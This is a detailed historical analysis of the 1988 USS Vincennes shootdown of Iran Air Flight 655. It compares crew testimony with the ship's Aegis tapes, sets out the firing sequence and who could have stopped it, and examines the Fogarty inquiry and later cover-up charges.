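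| 0650Z | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | Mode II code 1100 and "F-14"; 9,000 feet, according to the identification supervisor |
| 0651Z | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 353 knots | 8,000 to 9,000 feet at 30 miles, according to the anti-air warfare coordinator |
| 0652Z | 25 miles, 8,400 feet; 22 miles, 9,200 feet; about 360 knots | 12,000 feet at 25 miles; 10,300 feet at 22 miles; descending by 20 miles |
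| 0653Z | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots; 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | 11,000 feet at 15 miles, then "descending"; 7,700 or 7,800 feet, according to two others |
| 0654Z | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots; 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Between 6,000 and 8,000 feet at launch, according to several operators; 10,000 feet and falling, according to the tactical information coordinator |

People mostly remembered the airliner as higher than it was when it was far away, and much lower than it was when it was close. Taken in order, their figures amount to a quick climb followed by a dive. The ship's written report, sent almost ten hours after the shootdown, still put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots. The tapes show it passing 7,800 feet twice, first while climbing about 27 miles from the ship, and again while falling half a minute after the missiles hit.

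### 0647Z to 0649Z: a new track from Bandar Abbas

Before the radar detected the airliner over the runway, the crew had only one suspicious aircraft to watch, an Iranian P-3 patrol plane 62 miles to the west. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator followed standing orders and labelled it "unknown assumed enemy".

The crew may have been using the word "F-14" within the first minute. Golf Whiskey and the sailor who spoke on the civil distress frequency both believed they had heard it from the ship's signals intelligence room. The tactical information coordinator remembered hearing "possible F-4". The man in the signals room denied reporting an F-14. The investigators thought the alert had probably come from that room, but their only evidence against his denial was other people's memories.

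At 0648Z the identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable on his console. Cox writes that the anti-air warfare coordinator, who had asked for the check, was told there was no such flight. The crew also challenged the P-3 on both distress frequencies, and its pilot answered that he was on a search mission and would keep clear of the ship. Meanwhile the frigate Sides had also picked up the airliner, and the computers replaced its first track number, 4474, with the one Sides had assigned, 4131.

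At 0649Z the anti-air warfare coordinator ordered warnings to the new track. The first went out on the military distress frequency when the aircraft was 40 miles away. Few ships or aircraft besides the Vincennes could have helped to identify it. Neither the Montgomery nor an American early-warning aircraft that had just taken off from the carrier USS Forrestal ever had it on radar.

### 0650Z and 0651Z: "F-14" and "possible COMAIR"

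During the next minute the identification supervisor announced over the internal voice net that he had a Mode II reply with code 1100 and a possible F-14. The reply probably came from another aircraft. The tactical information coordinator queried the track again and got only a Mode III reply. But the anti-air warfare coordinator and an air controller later said they had also seen code 1100, and many people in the room remembered hearing "F-14". A sailor labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen display.

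Golf Whiskey then radioed Less's headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was inbound at 32 miles and had ignored a warning. The investigators estimated that Rogers learned of the threat at about this time, in the same minute that his forward gun jammed.

At 0651Z, when the aircraft was 28 miles away, Golf Whiskey reported that the Vincennes would engage it at 20 miles unless it turned back. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The anti-air warfare coordinator ordered his men to keep challenging it.

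One officer in the CIC saw the track climbing slowly, at what he took to be 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air, to Rogers and Golf Whiskey. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label, and it stayed on the screen.

### 0652Z: the captain waits at 20 miles

When the aircraft reached 20 miles, it was climbing through about 10,000 feet. Golf Whiskey asked to engage, as planned. Rogers held off because the ship's electronic warfare equipment had detected no radar signals that would confirm a fighter. This was only weak evidence against an F-14, since, as Rogers knew, a fighter can approach with its radar off. He ordered the crew to illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar, but the tapes show that they had not completed the console steps for this. The system assigned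 an illuminator to the track only after he had turned the firing key.

Golf Whiskey later said the aircraft had seemed to veer towards the Montgomery after Rogers gave this order. The tapes show no such turn. The recorded course was 210 or 211 degrees during this minute and 211 degrees at the start of 0654Z.

Some of the crew also placed the start of the descent here. The man who spoke on the military distress frequency testified that the altitude began to fall between 25 and 20 miles, and that he said so on an internal net without giving a track number. The missile system supervisor also remembered a falling altitude at 20 miles. But the sailor on the civil distress frequency remembered reading 10,500 feet, which fits the tapes, and did not recall any reports of a descent.

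The investigators took the delay as a sign that Rogers understood how serious firing would be. The delay gave him about 80 more seconds at the aircraft's recorded speed.

### The warnings

The investigators' timeline lists nine warnings to the airliner, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that also investigated the shootdown, counted seven military and four civil. The difference hardly matters, because the airliner had no radio for the military frequency, as UPI (1988) reported from ICAO's summary. Rezaian could not have heard any of the calls to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". He could have heard only these four:

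- At 0650Z the Vincennes called an "unknown aircraft" on course 206 at 316 knots, gave its latitude and longitude, and asked it to remain clear.
- At 0651Z she called an "unidentified aircraft" on course 207 at 350 knots and 7,000 feet. She said that it was "standing into danger" and asked it to turn to 270 degrees, due west.
- At 0652Z she called an "unknown aircraft" on course 210 at 360 knots and 10,000 feet, and said that she was 20 miles away from it.
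- At 0653Z the Sides called the aircraft, less than a minute before the launch. The timeline summarises this call as addressed to an aircraft with the Mode III code 6760.

The altitudes given in the warnings matched the ship's data, so the sailors giving the warnings had the correct figures. Anyone in the CIC who followed the warnings from 0649Z to 0652Z would have heard the aircraft's reported altitude rise from 4,000 to 10,000 feet.

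The Vincennes did transmit the warnings. The British frigate HMS Beaver, about 75 miles away, recorded those on the civil frequency, although an Italian warship nearby did not hear them. It is not known whether Rezaian heard them, because investigators never had the airliner's voice recorder. Iran Air told its crews to monitor the civil distress frequency at all times. Crowe assumed that the pilots had failed to do so and called it "significantly negligent". The American investigators were less severe and thought Rezaian probably was not listening because he was busy with the climb and had to speak to both the approach controllers and the air traffic centre in Tehran.

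Even if the pilot was listening, he may not have realised that the calls were for him. None of the three from the Vincennes used his flight number or transponder code, so he would have had to compare the course, height and position they gave with his own instruments while flying the climb. The speed would have misled him, because the ship gave ground speed measured by radar. When it called an aircraft at 350 knots, his airspeed indicator would have shown about 300. He could also have thought the calls were for the Iranian P-3, which the Vincennes had challenged on the same frequency a few minutes earlier. The American investigators called the standard warnings ambiguous because a pilot could not tell which aircraft a ship meant. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, it remains uncertain whether the crew could have quickly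 recognised that the Vincennes was challenging them.

The Sides's call was probably the best of the four. If the frigate's operator read out the code 6760, Rezaian could have matched it to his transponder at once. But by then he had less than a minute to hear the call, understand it and turn.

Rezaian was certainly listening to the air traffic control channels, on which he spoke to controllers in English during the flight, but Cox notes that the American ships sent no warnings on them. The controllers at Bandar Abbas and Tehran either did not hear the distress calls or did not pass them on.

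### From 0653Z to impact

At 15 miles the tactical information coordinator still had the altitude about right, at 11,000 feet. He began to call out updates whenever there was a gap on the voice net. He later explained that he wanted to keep the senior officers from forgetting the aircraft while they fought the boats. Then he began to report that the aircraft was descending, and witnesses said he was yelling towards the end.

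Golf Whiskey accepted these reports and told Rogers that the aircraft had left its route and was diving towards the ship at increasing speed. The aircraft was speeding up, but only gradually, as it had since take-off, and it was still climbing.

It is uncertain exactly when the first "descending" report was made. Crowe wrote that Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 0653:45Z, and that the first false report came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The recorded ranges put the aircraft at 15 miles nearer 0653:30Z, so these figures are approximate. The coordinator remembered reporting a lower altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. At its recorded speed, the aircraft would have reached 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. The coordinator was probably wrong about the range, because Rogers listed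 the falling altitude among his reasons for firing, and Golf Whiskey said he had heard of it before making his recommendation.

Rogers also had little distance left in which to act. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and his own missiles were less likely to stop an attacker within 10 miles. He was still directing the fight against the boats, which he considered the more immediate threat. The captain of the Sides had judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention to the P-3.

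At 06:54:05, Rogers turned the firing key, with the aircraft just under 12 miles away. While operators completed the remaining steps at their consoles, the Vincennes was sending another warning on the military frequency, and a background voice on the recording says "Standard missile". Rezaian had just reported to Bandar Abbas that he was climbing through 12,000 feet. According to Iran, he sent his last routine message 11 seconds before the launch.

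The first missile left the forward launcher at 06:54:22, when the airliner was 10 miles away at 12,950 feet, and another followed one second later. The sailor on the civil distress frequency was about to begin another warning, but the recording of that channel contains only the noise of the launch. At 06:54:43 the first missile hit Flight 655, which was 8 miles from the ship at 13,500 feet and still climbing towards its assigned altitude of 14,000 feet.

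## What was automatic on the Vincennes and who had to act before a missile could leave

The first missile left the Vincennes seventeen seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. The ship's tapes show what the crew and the computers each did during those seconds and the two minutes before them. We can use the tapes to test the common claims that Aegis fired by itself and that the crew overruled it after it identified an airliner.

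In 1988 the public could see little of this evidence. For weeks after the shootdown, people suspected that Aegis was at fault. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* (1988) reported that Navy leaders had feared for the system's reputation until findings leaked that the operators were to blame. That August the Pentagon released a 53-page unclassified version of the inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* (1988). It left the section on doctrine blank, removed the finding on who could release weapons and cut most mentions of button presses. A fuller text, released later, restores most of this material.

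### The rules in force on 3 July

The fuller text from the U.S. Department of Defense contains the doctrine statements described above. If the system sent one IFF query a minute, it would have queried Flight 655 about seven times.

Among the legible rules, only HIFASTTHR could change a track's identity. Flight 655 came nowhere near meeting its conditions.

| Condition | HIFASTTHR | Flight 655 | Result |
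|---|---|---|---|
| Existing label | "Unknown pending" or "unknown evaluated" | "Unknown assumed enemy" from the time it crossed the coast | Met at most briefly |
| Range | From 30 miles outward | 47 miles when detected, 10 at launch | Met until about 0651Z |
| Altitude | From 55,000 feet upward | 900 to 13,500 feet | Never met |
| Speed | 1,150 to 2,200 knots | At most 385 knots | Never met |

At its fastest, the airliner flew at a third of the rule's minimum speed. An operator had already labelled the track by hand under a standing order that was much less selective than the computer's rule.

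The investigators also found that no target set off an alert during the engagement. This is hard to reconcile with the alert rules as listed. Flight 655 was inbound at 47 miles when the radar detected it. That was inside the 45-to-55-mile band of one alert, which applied at any altitude up to 90,000 feet. The plane later spent about two and a half minutes inside the 15-to-30-mile band of the other alert.

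The crew may have entered these alerts without switching them on, or the alerts may have had conditions that the list omits. An alert would probably have changed little, since seven operators had selected the track on their consoles within the first minute. But the discrepancy suggests that the list does not fully describe the ship's settings.

Censors also blacked out the list's entire first item and the details of a rule for dropping tracks. The investigators took much of the list from an exhibit called "Weapons Doctrine", so the hidden item could concern firing. The list therefore cannot rule out that the crew had an automatic firing rule active, but the button presses show that no such rule launched these two missiles.

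One weapon was definitely in an automatic setting. The Vincennes had two close-in guns, radar-directed weapons that shoot down missiles that get past the other defences. One was out of order, and the other was in "AAW AUTO" (automatic anti-air warfare), but a hold-fire setting blocked it from firing. The airliner never came close enough for such a gun to matter. The 1988 version kept this detail but left out the doctrine, so the only automatic weapon setting its readers could find was for a gun that played no part in the shootdown.

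### The firing sequence

Only Rogers and the tactical action officer, who was busy with the boats, had authority to release weapons. After Rogers released them, the anti-air warfare coordinator still had to order the engagement at his console, and the missile system supervisor had to obtain an illuminator and authorise the firing.

The difficulties began at 0652Z, when Rogers ordered the crew to illuminate the aircraft. The missile system supervisor pressed "request radiation assign", but the system rejected the request because neither the coordinator nor the identification supervisor had authorised it. He kept trying while the coordinator pressed several buttons in the wrong order.

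| Time | Missile system supervisor | Anti-air warfare coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 0652Z | Pressed "request radiation assign" 13 times without effect | Pressed "assign", which began the authorisation |
| 0653Z | Pressed it 10 more times without effect | Pressed "engage", "assign" and "engage" again; the console kept showing "select weapon" |
| Early 0654Z | | Pressed "engage" twice more and got the same message |
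| 06:54:05 | | *Rogers turned the firing key* |
| 06:54:08 | | Pressed "Standard missile"; the console showed "order sent" |
| By 06:54:19 | Pressed "request radiation assign" again and got an illuminator; asked for spoken confirmation of the order | Confirmed the order |
| 06:54:19 | Pressed "firing authorize" | |
| 06:54:22 | *First missile launched* | |

The entries add up to 23 unsuccessful presses of "request radiation assign", or 22 if a group of eight includes the first press. The next press worked because the coordinator had finally selected a weapon.

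These failures occurred because the operators had not completed the steps in order. The system would have rejected the same presses against a real F-14, so the failures were not warnings about the target. The "select weapon" message showed the coordinator how to continue the engagement but gave him no reason to reconsider it.

The coordinator first pressed "engage" during 0653Z. Rogers made his decision in the second half of that minute, and the timeline is not precise enough to show which came first. If the coordinator had pressed the correct button straight away, the firing key would probably still have prevented a launch. Turning the key triggered alerts about upgrading both launchers, which suggests the launchers had not been ready to fire before then.

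By the definitions used here, the Vincennes fired in manual mode. One operator chose the missile, and another requested the illuminator and authorised the launch. These steps took 14 of the 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. The launch could arguably be called semi-automatic, because the computer chose which illuminator to use and the timeline does not name a mode, but it was not automatic.

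Much of what followed was automatic. The first missile left three seconds after the supervisor authorised it. The second left a second later, and the timeline shows no separate button press for it. The system switched from one illuminator to another as the missiles began homing on the airliner. Eight seconds after the first hit, it sent the coordinator a "probable kill" message.

On 3 July, the missiles would have stayed on the ship if Rogers had not turned the key or if either operator had stopped before the final step, so nobody had to override the computer to save the airliner. A reference article from EBSCO describes Aegis as an automatic system that its crew could monitor and override, which fits the automatic mode but gives the wrong impression of what happened that day.

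### Who could have stopped the launch

Rogers had the clearest opportunity to stop the launch. He had already declined to fire at 20 miles, and he could have waited again before turning the key. The coordinator could have withheld the weapon selection, and the missile system supervisor could have refused to authorise the launch.

The supervisor made one check, asking the coordinator to confirm the order aloud. This could establish that the order was genuine, but not whether the aircraft was an F-14 or whether it was descending.

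The firing sequence required three people to act, but it did not ensure that each judged the target independently. The coordinator later remembered the aircraft as far lower than it was, and the supervisor remembered it descending. If they believed this at the time, neither man had much reason to stop the launch.

The first hit came 21 seconds after the first launch. Because the missiles homed on the illuminator's reflection, switching it off might in principle have made them miss. The timeline records no attempt to do this. Someone would have had to discover the mistake almost immediately, and the ship was still reporting that it had shot down an F-14 at 0719Z, 25 minutes after the launch.

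### Rear Admiral Less's consent

The only check from outside the ship came at 0651Z, when Less agreed to the plan to engage at 20 miles but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He controlled no part of the firing sequence. Rogers did not strictly need his consent, because the rules of engagement allowed the commander on the scene to declare a force hostile when he had to defend himself and had no time to consult his superiors. But Less was senior to Rogers and could have told him to hold fire or asked for more evidence.

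According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Less took into account that the Vincennes had identified an F-14 and reported it inbound, and that he had told the ship to warn it. The identification and the report came from the ship whose judgement he was supposed to be checking, and the warning was his own instruction, so none of the three was independent evidence about the aircraft.

Less had no live data to compare with the report, because his Link 11 receiver was out of order. The Vincennes's computers were transmitting the correct altitudes over that link: 8,500 feet at 0651Z, 10,500 feet at 0653Z and 12,500 feet at 0654Z. With a working receiver, his staff could have seen the supposed attacker climbing as it approached the ship.

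This would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, and Less gave his consent before most of the reports of a descent. But his staff would have had almost three more minutes to question the identification. The airline timetable might also have helped them. They had a copy in the operations office but had not plotted the flights or routes in the room where they followed the fighting.

The investigators judged that Less was right to consent given the information he had, and attributed his consent partly to his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis's capability. But he was relying on an officer's spoken report, and the system's own track data did not support the F-14 identification. A commander who trusts a ship because of its computers needs to know whether he is being told what the computers recorded or what someone concluded from it.

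Cox notes that earlier that morning, when Less approved fire on the gunboats, Less also lacked information: he did not know that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters. Less had the authority to intervene in both decisions by radio, but he did not have enough information to examine either.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares how West Point cadets and members of the public respond to advice from an algorithm. It cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's recommendation in favour of one's own judgement. According to the paper, Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner", and the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

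The record contains no such output. The labels "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14" both came from people. As Admiral Crowe wrote, identifying the type of aircraft was a job for people. The system designated the track tactically significant at 0648Z, but the timeline does not show whether a person or a rule caused this.

The data Aegis recorded fit an airliner, but somebody had to interpret them. On the frigate Sides, which did not have Aegis, one sailor read a Mode III code and an altitude of 7,000 feet and concluded that this was a "Haj" flight. That was the crews' nickname for the regular Iran Air service. He and a shipmate remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The timeline records no message about it to the Vincennes.

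The Vincennes also had an electronic warfare receiver that could recognise the Airbus's weather radar, which might have given positive evidence that the aircraft was an airliner. Neither the Vincennes nor the two frigates detected that radar. It had a narrow beam, and the investigators concluded that the aircraft's position and raised nose kept the receiver from picking it up, if the pilots had it switched on at all. The crew therefore could not use the lack of a signal to tell an airliner from a fighter flying with its radar off.

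Kahn and colleagues are right that the computer data were accurate and that the crew acted on something else. Golf Whiskey's testimony partly supports their interpretation. He said he had realised that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he considered reliable. But he was describing a choice to trust his colleagues' reports without checking the altitude on his own console, not a choice to reject a recommendation he had seen from a computer. Training a crew to accept recommendations would not have helped in 1988, because Aegis made no recommendation about what kind of aircraft this was.

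Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. Defense Department's inquiry, wrote that if Rogers had relied only on information from the Command and Decision system, he "might not have engaged". Crowe was more doubtful. He argued that the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14, and that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would have had to treat it as a possible enemy in much the same way. Crowe also thought it unlikely that the altitude alone would have settled the matter.

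Fogarty listed 16 main grounds for Rogers's decision. The system's data contradict four of them wholly or in part: the Mode II code, the descent, the turn towards the Montgomery and the manoeuvre into an attack position. Most of the other twelve could have applied to any airliner that left Bandar Abbas during the gunfight and did not answer the radio. These twelve included the shared airfield, the course towards the ship, the attack on the Stark and the holiday warning. The data would therefore have removed the strongest signs that this aircraft was attacking, but would not have shown that it was harmless, so Fogarty's "might" seems about right.

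## The Fogarty investigation and the disputes over the official account

Shortly after the shootdown, Admiral Crowe told the public that the Vincennes had fired on an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the airline corridor. The dive, the speed and the location were all wrong. After the Pentagon released Fogarty's findings in August, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* listed the contradictions. The table adds exact figures from the ship's tapes.

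| Point | Crowe's first account | Tapes and Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 385 knots at launch, or 443 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 12,950 feet at launch and climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside it, a little over 3 miles from the centre line |
| Transponder | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | Mode III code 6760 and no military code |

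Most of the errors had come up the chain of command from the ship. According to the US Department of Defense, at 0727Z Less's headquarters reported the ship's claimed F-14 as a confirmed kill. By 0915Z the Joint Chiefs had heard from Dubai that an airliner was down. At 1445Z the headquarters referred to a "probable F-14" and noted that Flight 655 was overdue. But the ship's written report, sent at 1630Z, still described a descending F-14. Crowe's figures were close to those in the ship's report, which gave, for example, a speed of 445 knots (512 miles an hour).

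He was probably repeating what the ship had reported, since nobody had yet read the tapes. Analysts at Dahlgren had finished and checked their first analysis by 8 July, so some officials probably knew within a week that the aircraft had been climbing, but the public learned it only from leaks in August. On 19 August Crowe himself listed the reports of a descent, a military signal and a plane outside its corridor among the crew's mistakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

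### How Fogarty's team worked

General Crist ordered the investigation on 3 July and gave it to Fogarty, the director of policy and plans on his staff. Crist's command oversaw American operations in the Gulf and had issued the rules of engagement, so Fogarty had to judge orders from his own headquarters as well as the conduct of the Vincennes.

Fogarty reached Bahrain on 5 July with five officers, and two more joined within days. They interviewed sailors aboard the Vincennes, the Montgomery, the Sides and Less's flagship, and held formal hearings from 13 to 19 July. Less, Rogers, Golf Whiskey and the tactical action officer were formal parties to the inquiry. The record grew to more than 300 exhibits.

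Some of the Dahlgren specialists who had read out the ship's tapes flew to Bahrain with representatives of the Navy's Aegis programme. They compared each operator's statement with the data at his console and the buttons he had pressed. This comparison was the best part of the inquiry. With only testimony, investigators might well have concluded that the aircraft had descended, because several witnesses agreed that it had.

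It also meant that people responsible for Aegis helped assess the system. Time reported suspicions in Washington that the leaks about human error were meant to protect Aegis, on which the Navy's 14 carrier groups depended. The suspicion is weak on altitude, because the airliner's transponder and witnesses on the Sides, which had no Aegis, support the tapes. It is stronger on whether the system presented its data well, which the tapes could not settle.

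When the testimony differed from the tapes, Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that stress and expectation had distorted what the crew perceived. They arrived after the hearings had closed, so none of the four parties could question them about this theory at the hearings.

Fogarty also had no flight recorder, wreckage or official passenger list from Iran, although the United States had asked for them through diplomatic channels. He signed his report on 28 July, 25 days after the shootdown.

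### Fogarty's verdict

Fogarty concluded that the Vincennes had not knowingly shot down an airliner and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent or culpable. He thought Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that Rogers and Less had applied the rules of engagement correctly to both the boats and the aircraft. He found that Aegis had worked as designed. He recommended no disciplinary action and no change to the rules.

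The judgement that Rogers was prudent depends on which information counts. In the fuller text, Fogarty refers to information "available to and used by" the captain, but the version the US Department of Defense released in 1988 has only "used by". The shorter wording is easier to defend, because the correct altitude was available to anyone who selected the track and looked at his character read-out. Rogers told the investigators he did not usually work from his own read-out because his operators were better trained to read theirs.

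Both versions say Iran shared responsibility because it let an airliner fly fairly low and close to the fighting, but only the 1988 version says the hostilities had been going on for several hours. That is true only if they began when the Montgomery first saw the boats, more than three hours before take-off. The shots near the American helicopter came 32 minutes before take-off, and the American ships opened fire only four minutes before it.

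Iran's military had warned the Bandar Abbas tower about fighting before, so it was reasonable to expect a warning on 3 July. But someone would have had to recognise the danger and reach the tower within about half an hour. Together, these points support Fogarty's finding of shared responsibility better than Crowe's judgement that Iran's actions were the "proximate cause" and that Iran bore the principal blame.

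Some of Fogarty's recommendations were meant to prevent another airliner from being shot down. He wanted ships to include an aircraft's Mode III code in their warnings, so that a pilot could tell that the warning was for him. He also wanted the United States to tell Iran that it would presume fixed-wing aircraft over the Gulf harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected both proposals. He considered the task force's newly revised warning adequate and said that ICAO was already handling the second proposal's subject.

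### Where Crist and Crowe disagreed

Two reviewers endorsed Fogarty's report, Crist on 5 August and Crowe on 18 August, and both supported Rogers's decision to fire. Crist wrote that one might criticise Rogers for neglecting the air picture, but he considered this a matter of judgement because Rogers thought the boats were more dangerous and had good reason to trust his adviser.

Crist was much harder on the adviser, Golf Whiskey. He wrote that in the last minute and forty seconds Golf Whiskey had passed on the false report of a descent as fact, although a glance at the read-out directly in front of him would have shown the altitude rising. Crist thought this last report "may have been pivotal".

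He also thought Rogers's change to the watch positions had weakened a safeguard, because a more experienced anti-air warfare coordinator might have caught the error. But he accepted that the ship's earlier exercises had given Rogers no reason to foresee this.

Crist therefore rejected the recommendation against any disciplinary or administrative action and issued a non-punitive letter of censure to Golf Whiskey, whom the Los Angeles Times identified as Lieutenant Commander Lustig. The fuller text blacks out the censure, but the 1988 version includes Crist's reasons for it.

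Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter because he did not think the officer's performance amounted to culpability. He added that such a letter is a private lesson that stays out of an officer's record, and that publicity had made it impossible to keep this one private. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the withdrawal on 19 August.

Crowe also disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. He said at the press conference that the mistakes, even taken together, did not change the picture decisively. In his view, Rogers faced problems that he "could not control or discount", including the gunboats, an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield heading straight for the ship, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time. Carlucci likewise spoke of a "sense of inexorability", according to the Los Angeles Times. He mentioned 12 unanswered radio challenges, although the inquiry's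 timeline lists nine.

Rogers's own behaviour suggests that the outcome was less inevitable than this. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he had already been told that it was an F-14, and he knew that it was approaching and had not answered warnings, but he held his fire. By the time he turned the key, the aircraft had come within the 13-mile range of a Maverick missile and Golf Whiskey had told him that it was diving. Crowe gave more weight to the range, and Crist to the reported dive. Both changes came within about half a minute, so nobody can now separate their effects.

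The case for censure holds even if the captain would have fired anyway, because an adviser who passes on a false altitude without checking it has failed in his task. Crowe partly conceded this when he wrote that nobody can double-check every report in battle, but that Golf Whiskey or the coordinator should confirm important ones, such as a descending altitude, when the captain is about to fire.

The timing does affect how severely to judge Golf Whiskey. He had 100 seconds to look down at his console by Crist's account, but only 20 to 30 by Crowe's estimate. Even the shorter time was enough to read one number, which takes a few seconds.

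### Carlson and the ship's reputation

The strongest criticism from within the Navy came from Commander David Carlson, who commanded the Sides on 3 July. He wrote in the September 1989 issue of *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, that other officers in the Gulf had nicknamed the cruiser "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. He had watched the ship for a month before the shootdown and concluded that restraint "was not her long suit".

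The inquiry recorded four reasons why Carlson had judged the aircraft harmless: its course would not bring it close to the Sides, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, there were no signals from a fighter's radar, and earlier flights had caused no trouble. The first reason applied only to his ship, but Rogers could have considered the other three. One observer on the Sides remembered men in the ship's CIC shouting that the target was a commercial aircraft. He checked the display himself and read a civilian-type code and an altitude of about 11,000 feet.

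This evidence also raises the question of why the crew of Carlson's ship, the Sides, apparently did not pass their doubts on to Rogers, who had taken tactical control of the ship at 0651Z. Carlson could reasonably have assumed that the crew of a cruiser with better radar knew something he did not. But in that case, his own crew trusted Aegis in much the same way as Less did.

Others made similar complaints about Rogers. In July 1992 Newsweek published "Sea of Lies", a joint investigation with ABC News by John Barry and Roger Charles. The US Deadly Events' *1988 — July 3, USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655* page reproduces much of it. A participant in pre-deployment war games told the reporters that Rogers had repeatedly gone beyond the exercise's rules of engagement. In early June 1988, Rogers had ordered Captain Robert Hattan, then commander of the Sides, to close in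 on an Iranian warship. Hattan thought the order provocative and refused, and headquarters in Bahrain supported him.

The Hattan episode is better evidence than the nickname because it concerns a specific order that a superior headquarters declined to support. Neither shows that Rogers was careless about aircraft, and his delay at 20 miles suggests he was not.

### How the gunboat fight began

"Sea of Lies" called the official report a "pastiche of omissions, half-truths and outright deceptions" and accused Crowe of approving a cover-up. Its account of the morning is much less favourable to Rogers than Fogarty's. The table converts Newsweek's local times to Greenwich time.

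| Time | Fogarty's findings | Newsweek |
|---|---|---|
| 0333Z | The Montgomery reports armed boats | Rogers orders full speed towards them on his own initiative |
| 0412Z | The destroyer squadron commander sends the Vincennes north to investigate | The helicopter takes off ten minutes later |
| 0540Z | No entry | The commander finds the ship about 40 miles north of where he expected her and orders her south |
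| About 0615Z | Boats fire on the helicopter, and the ship goes north at high speed | The same, after the helicopter has followed the boats towards their base |
| 0639Z | The boats are closing on the American ships | The boats are moving about slowly in their own waters |

The main omission in Fogarty's findings is the order to turn south. Cox, writing for the Navy's history office, confirms that Rogers moved 50 miles from his station and that the squadron commander countermanded the move. According to Newsweek, Rogers obeyed reluctantly but left his helicopter behind. Its pilot later explained that he had followed the boats to see how many men they carried and how they were armed.

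Newsweek agrees with Fogarty that the boats fired first, so Crowe was right on that point. But when he said Iran had started the engagement, he left out the important fact that the Vincennes had ended up near the boats after her captain's superior had told him to leave.

It is harder to establish whether the boats were attacking when the Vincennes opened fire. At 0618Z her crew saw two groups of boats 7 to 8 miles away, and the distance then fell to about 4 miles. The investigators took this to mean that the boats were closing in. But in the 21 minutes before Rogers asked for permission to fire, a ship at 30 knots would have covered more than 10 miles, so the cruiser's own approach could account for the whole change in distance.

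There is other evidence for an attack. The Montgomery's captain said two boats had manoeuvred erratically and appeared to close on both ships, and Rogers said the boats kept coming after his first shot. The boats' crews could probably see the Vincennes from 4 miles away, since the inquiry's weather data give a visibility of 8 to 10 miles earlier that morning. Newsweek doubted that they could see it through the haze.

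The boats very likely shot at the ship after the fight began, although officials made this sound more certain than it was. At the August press conference, they said officers in the CIC had heard bullets strike the hull, but according to the findings, a repair party heard what "might have been" small-arms rounds. Rogers added that a later examination had found marks from shrapnel or spent bullets on the starboard bow.

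### Iranian waters and the 1992 hearing

Newsweek's best-known charge was that the Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters when she shot down the airliner. Fogarty knew this in July 1988. The fuller text of his report cites the ship's deck log to show that she entered Iranian waters during the engagement with the boats. The version released that August has empty brackets in place of this finding.

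The inquiry's other figures also place the Vincennes inside the 12-mile territorial sea that Iran claimed. The wreckage lay 6.5 miles east of the Iranian island of Hengam. When the first missile hit, the aircraft was 8 miles almost due north of the ship, and it drifted somewhat closer to the ship as it fell. The ship was therefore roughly 9 or 10 miles from the island. Its warnings on the military frequency nevertheless described it as operating in international waters.

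The Vincennes may also have violated Omani waters that morning. Newsweek describes a Navy film in which an Omani officer radios the ship to say that travelling at 30 knots is not innocent passage (the right of foreign ships to pass peacefully through territorial waters) and asks her to leave Oman's waters. In the film, the officers on the bridge smirk and do not reply. Fogarty's exhibits include a message from the American defence attaché in Muscat about an alleged violation of Omani waters, so the complaint reached American officials the same day.

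The rules of engagement restricted entry into Iranian waters, but after an attack a ship could pursue an attacker there for as long as the attacker remained an imminent threat. Fogarty's conclusion that Rogers followed the rules therefore depends on whether the boats were still threatening him or were going home.

The rules were American orders, however, and could not by themselves make the entry lawful. Newsweek called it a clear violation of international law. The United States claimed self-defence, and Fogarty's exhibits include Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves that right. Fogarty gave no separate opinion on whether pursuit into another country's waters was a proportionate response to about ten rounds fired near a helicopter.

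Crowe acknowledged on ABC's *Nightline* in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters, but he rejected the charge of a cover-up. According to Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies*, before he testified to the House Armed Services Committee that July, he had discredited a related claim that the United States had secretly seized several Iranian vessels besides the minelayer Iran Ajr, including one called the Rakish. Photographs that the Pentagon had released at the time contradicted the claim.

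The evidence about the ship's position comes from the Navy's own log, so an error about the Rakish does not weaken it. The public had good reason to feel misled about that position. But "cover-up" fits the public version better than the inquiry itself, since Fogarty recorded the entry and the censors removed it. The missing order to turn south is more damaging to Fogarty's own work, because even the fuller text omits it.

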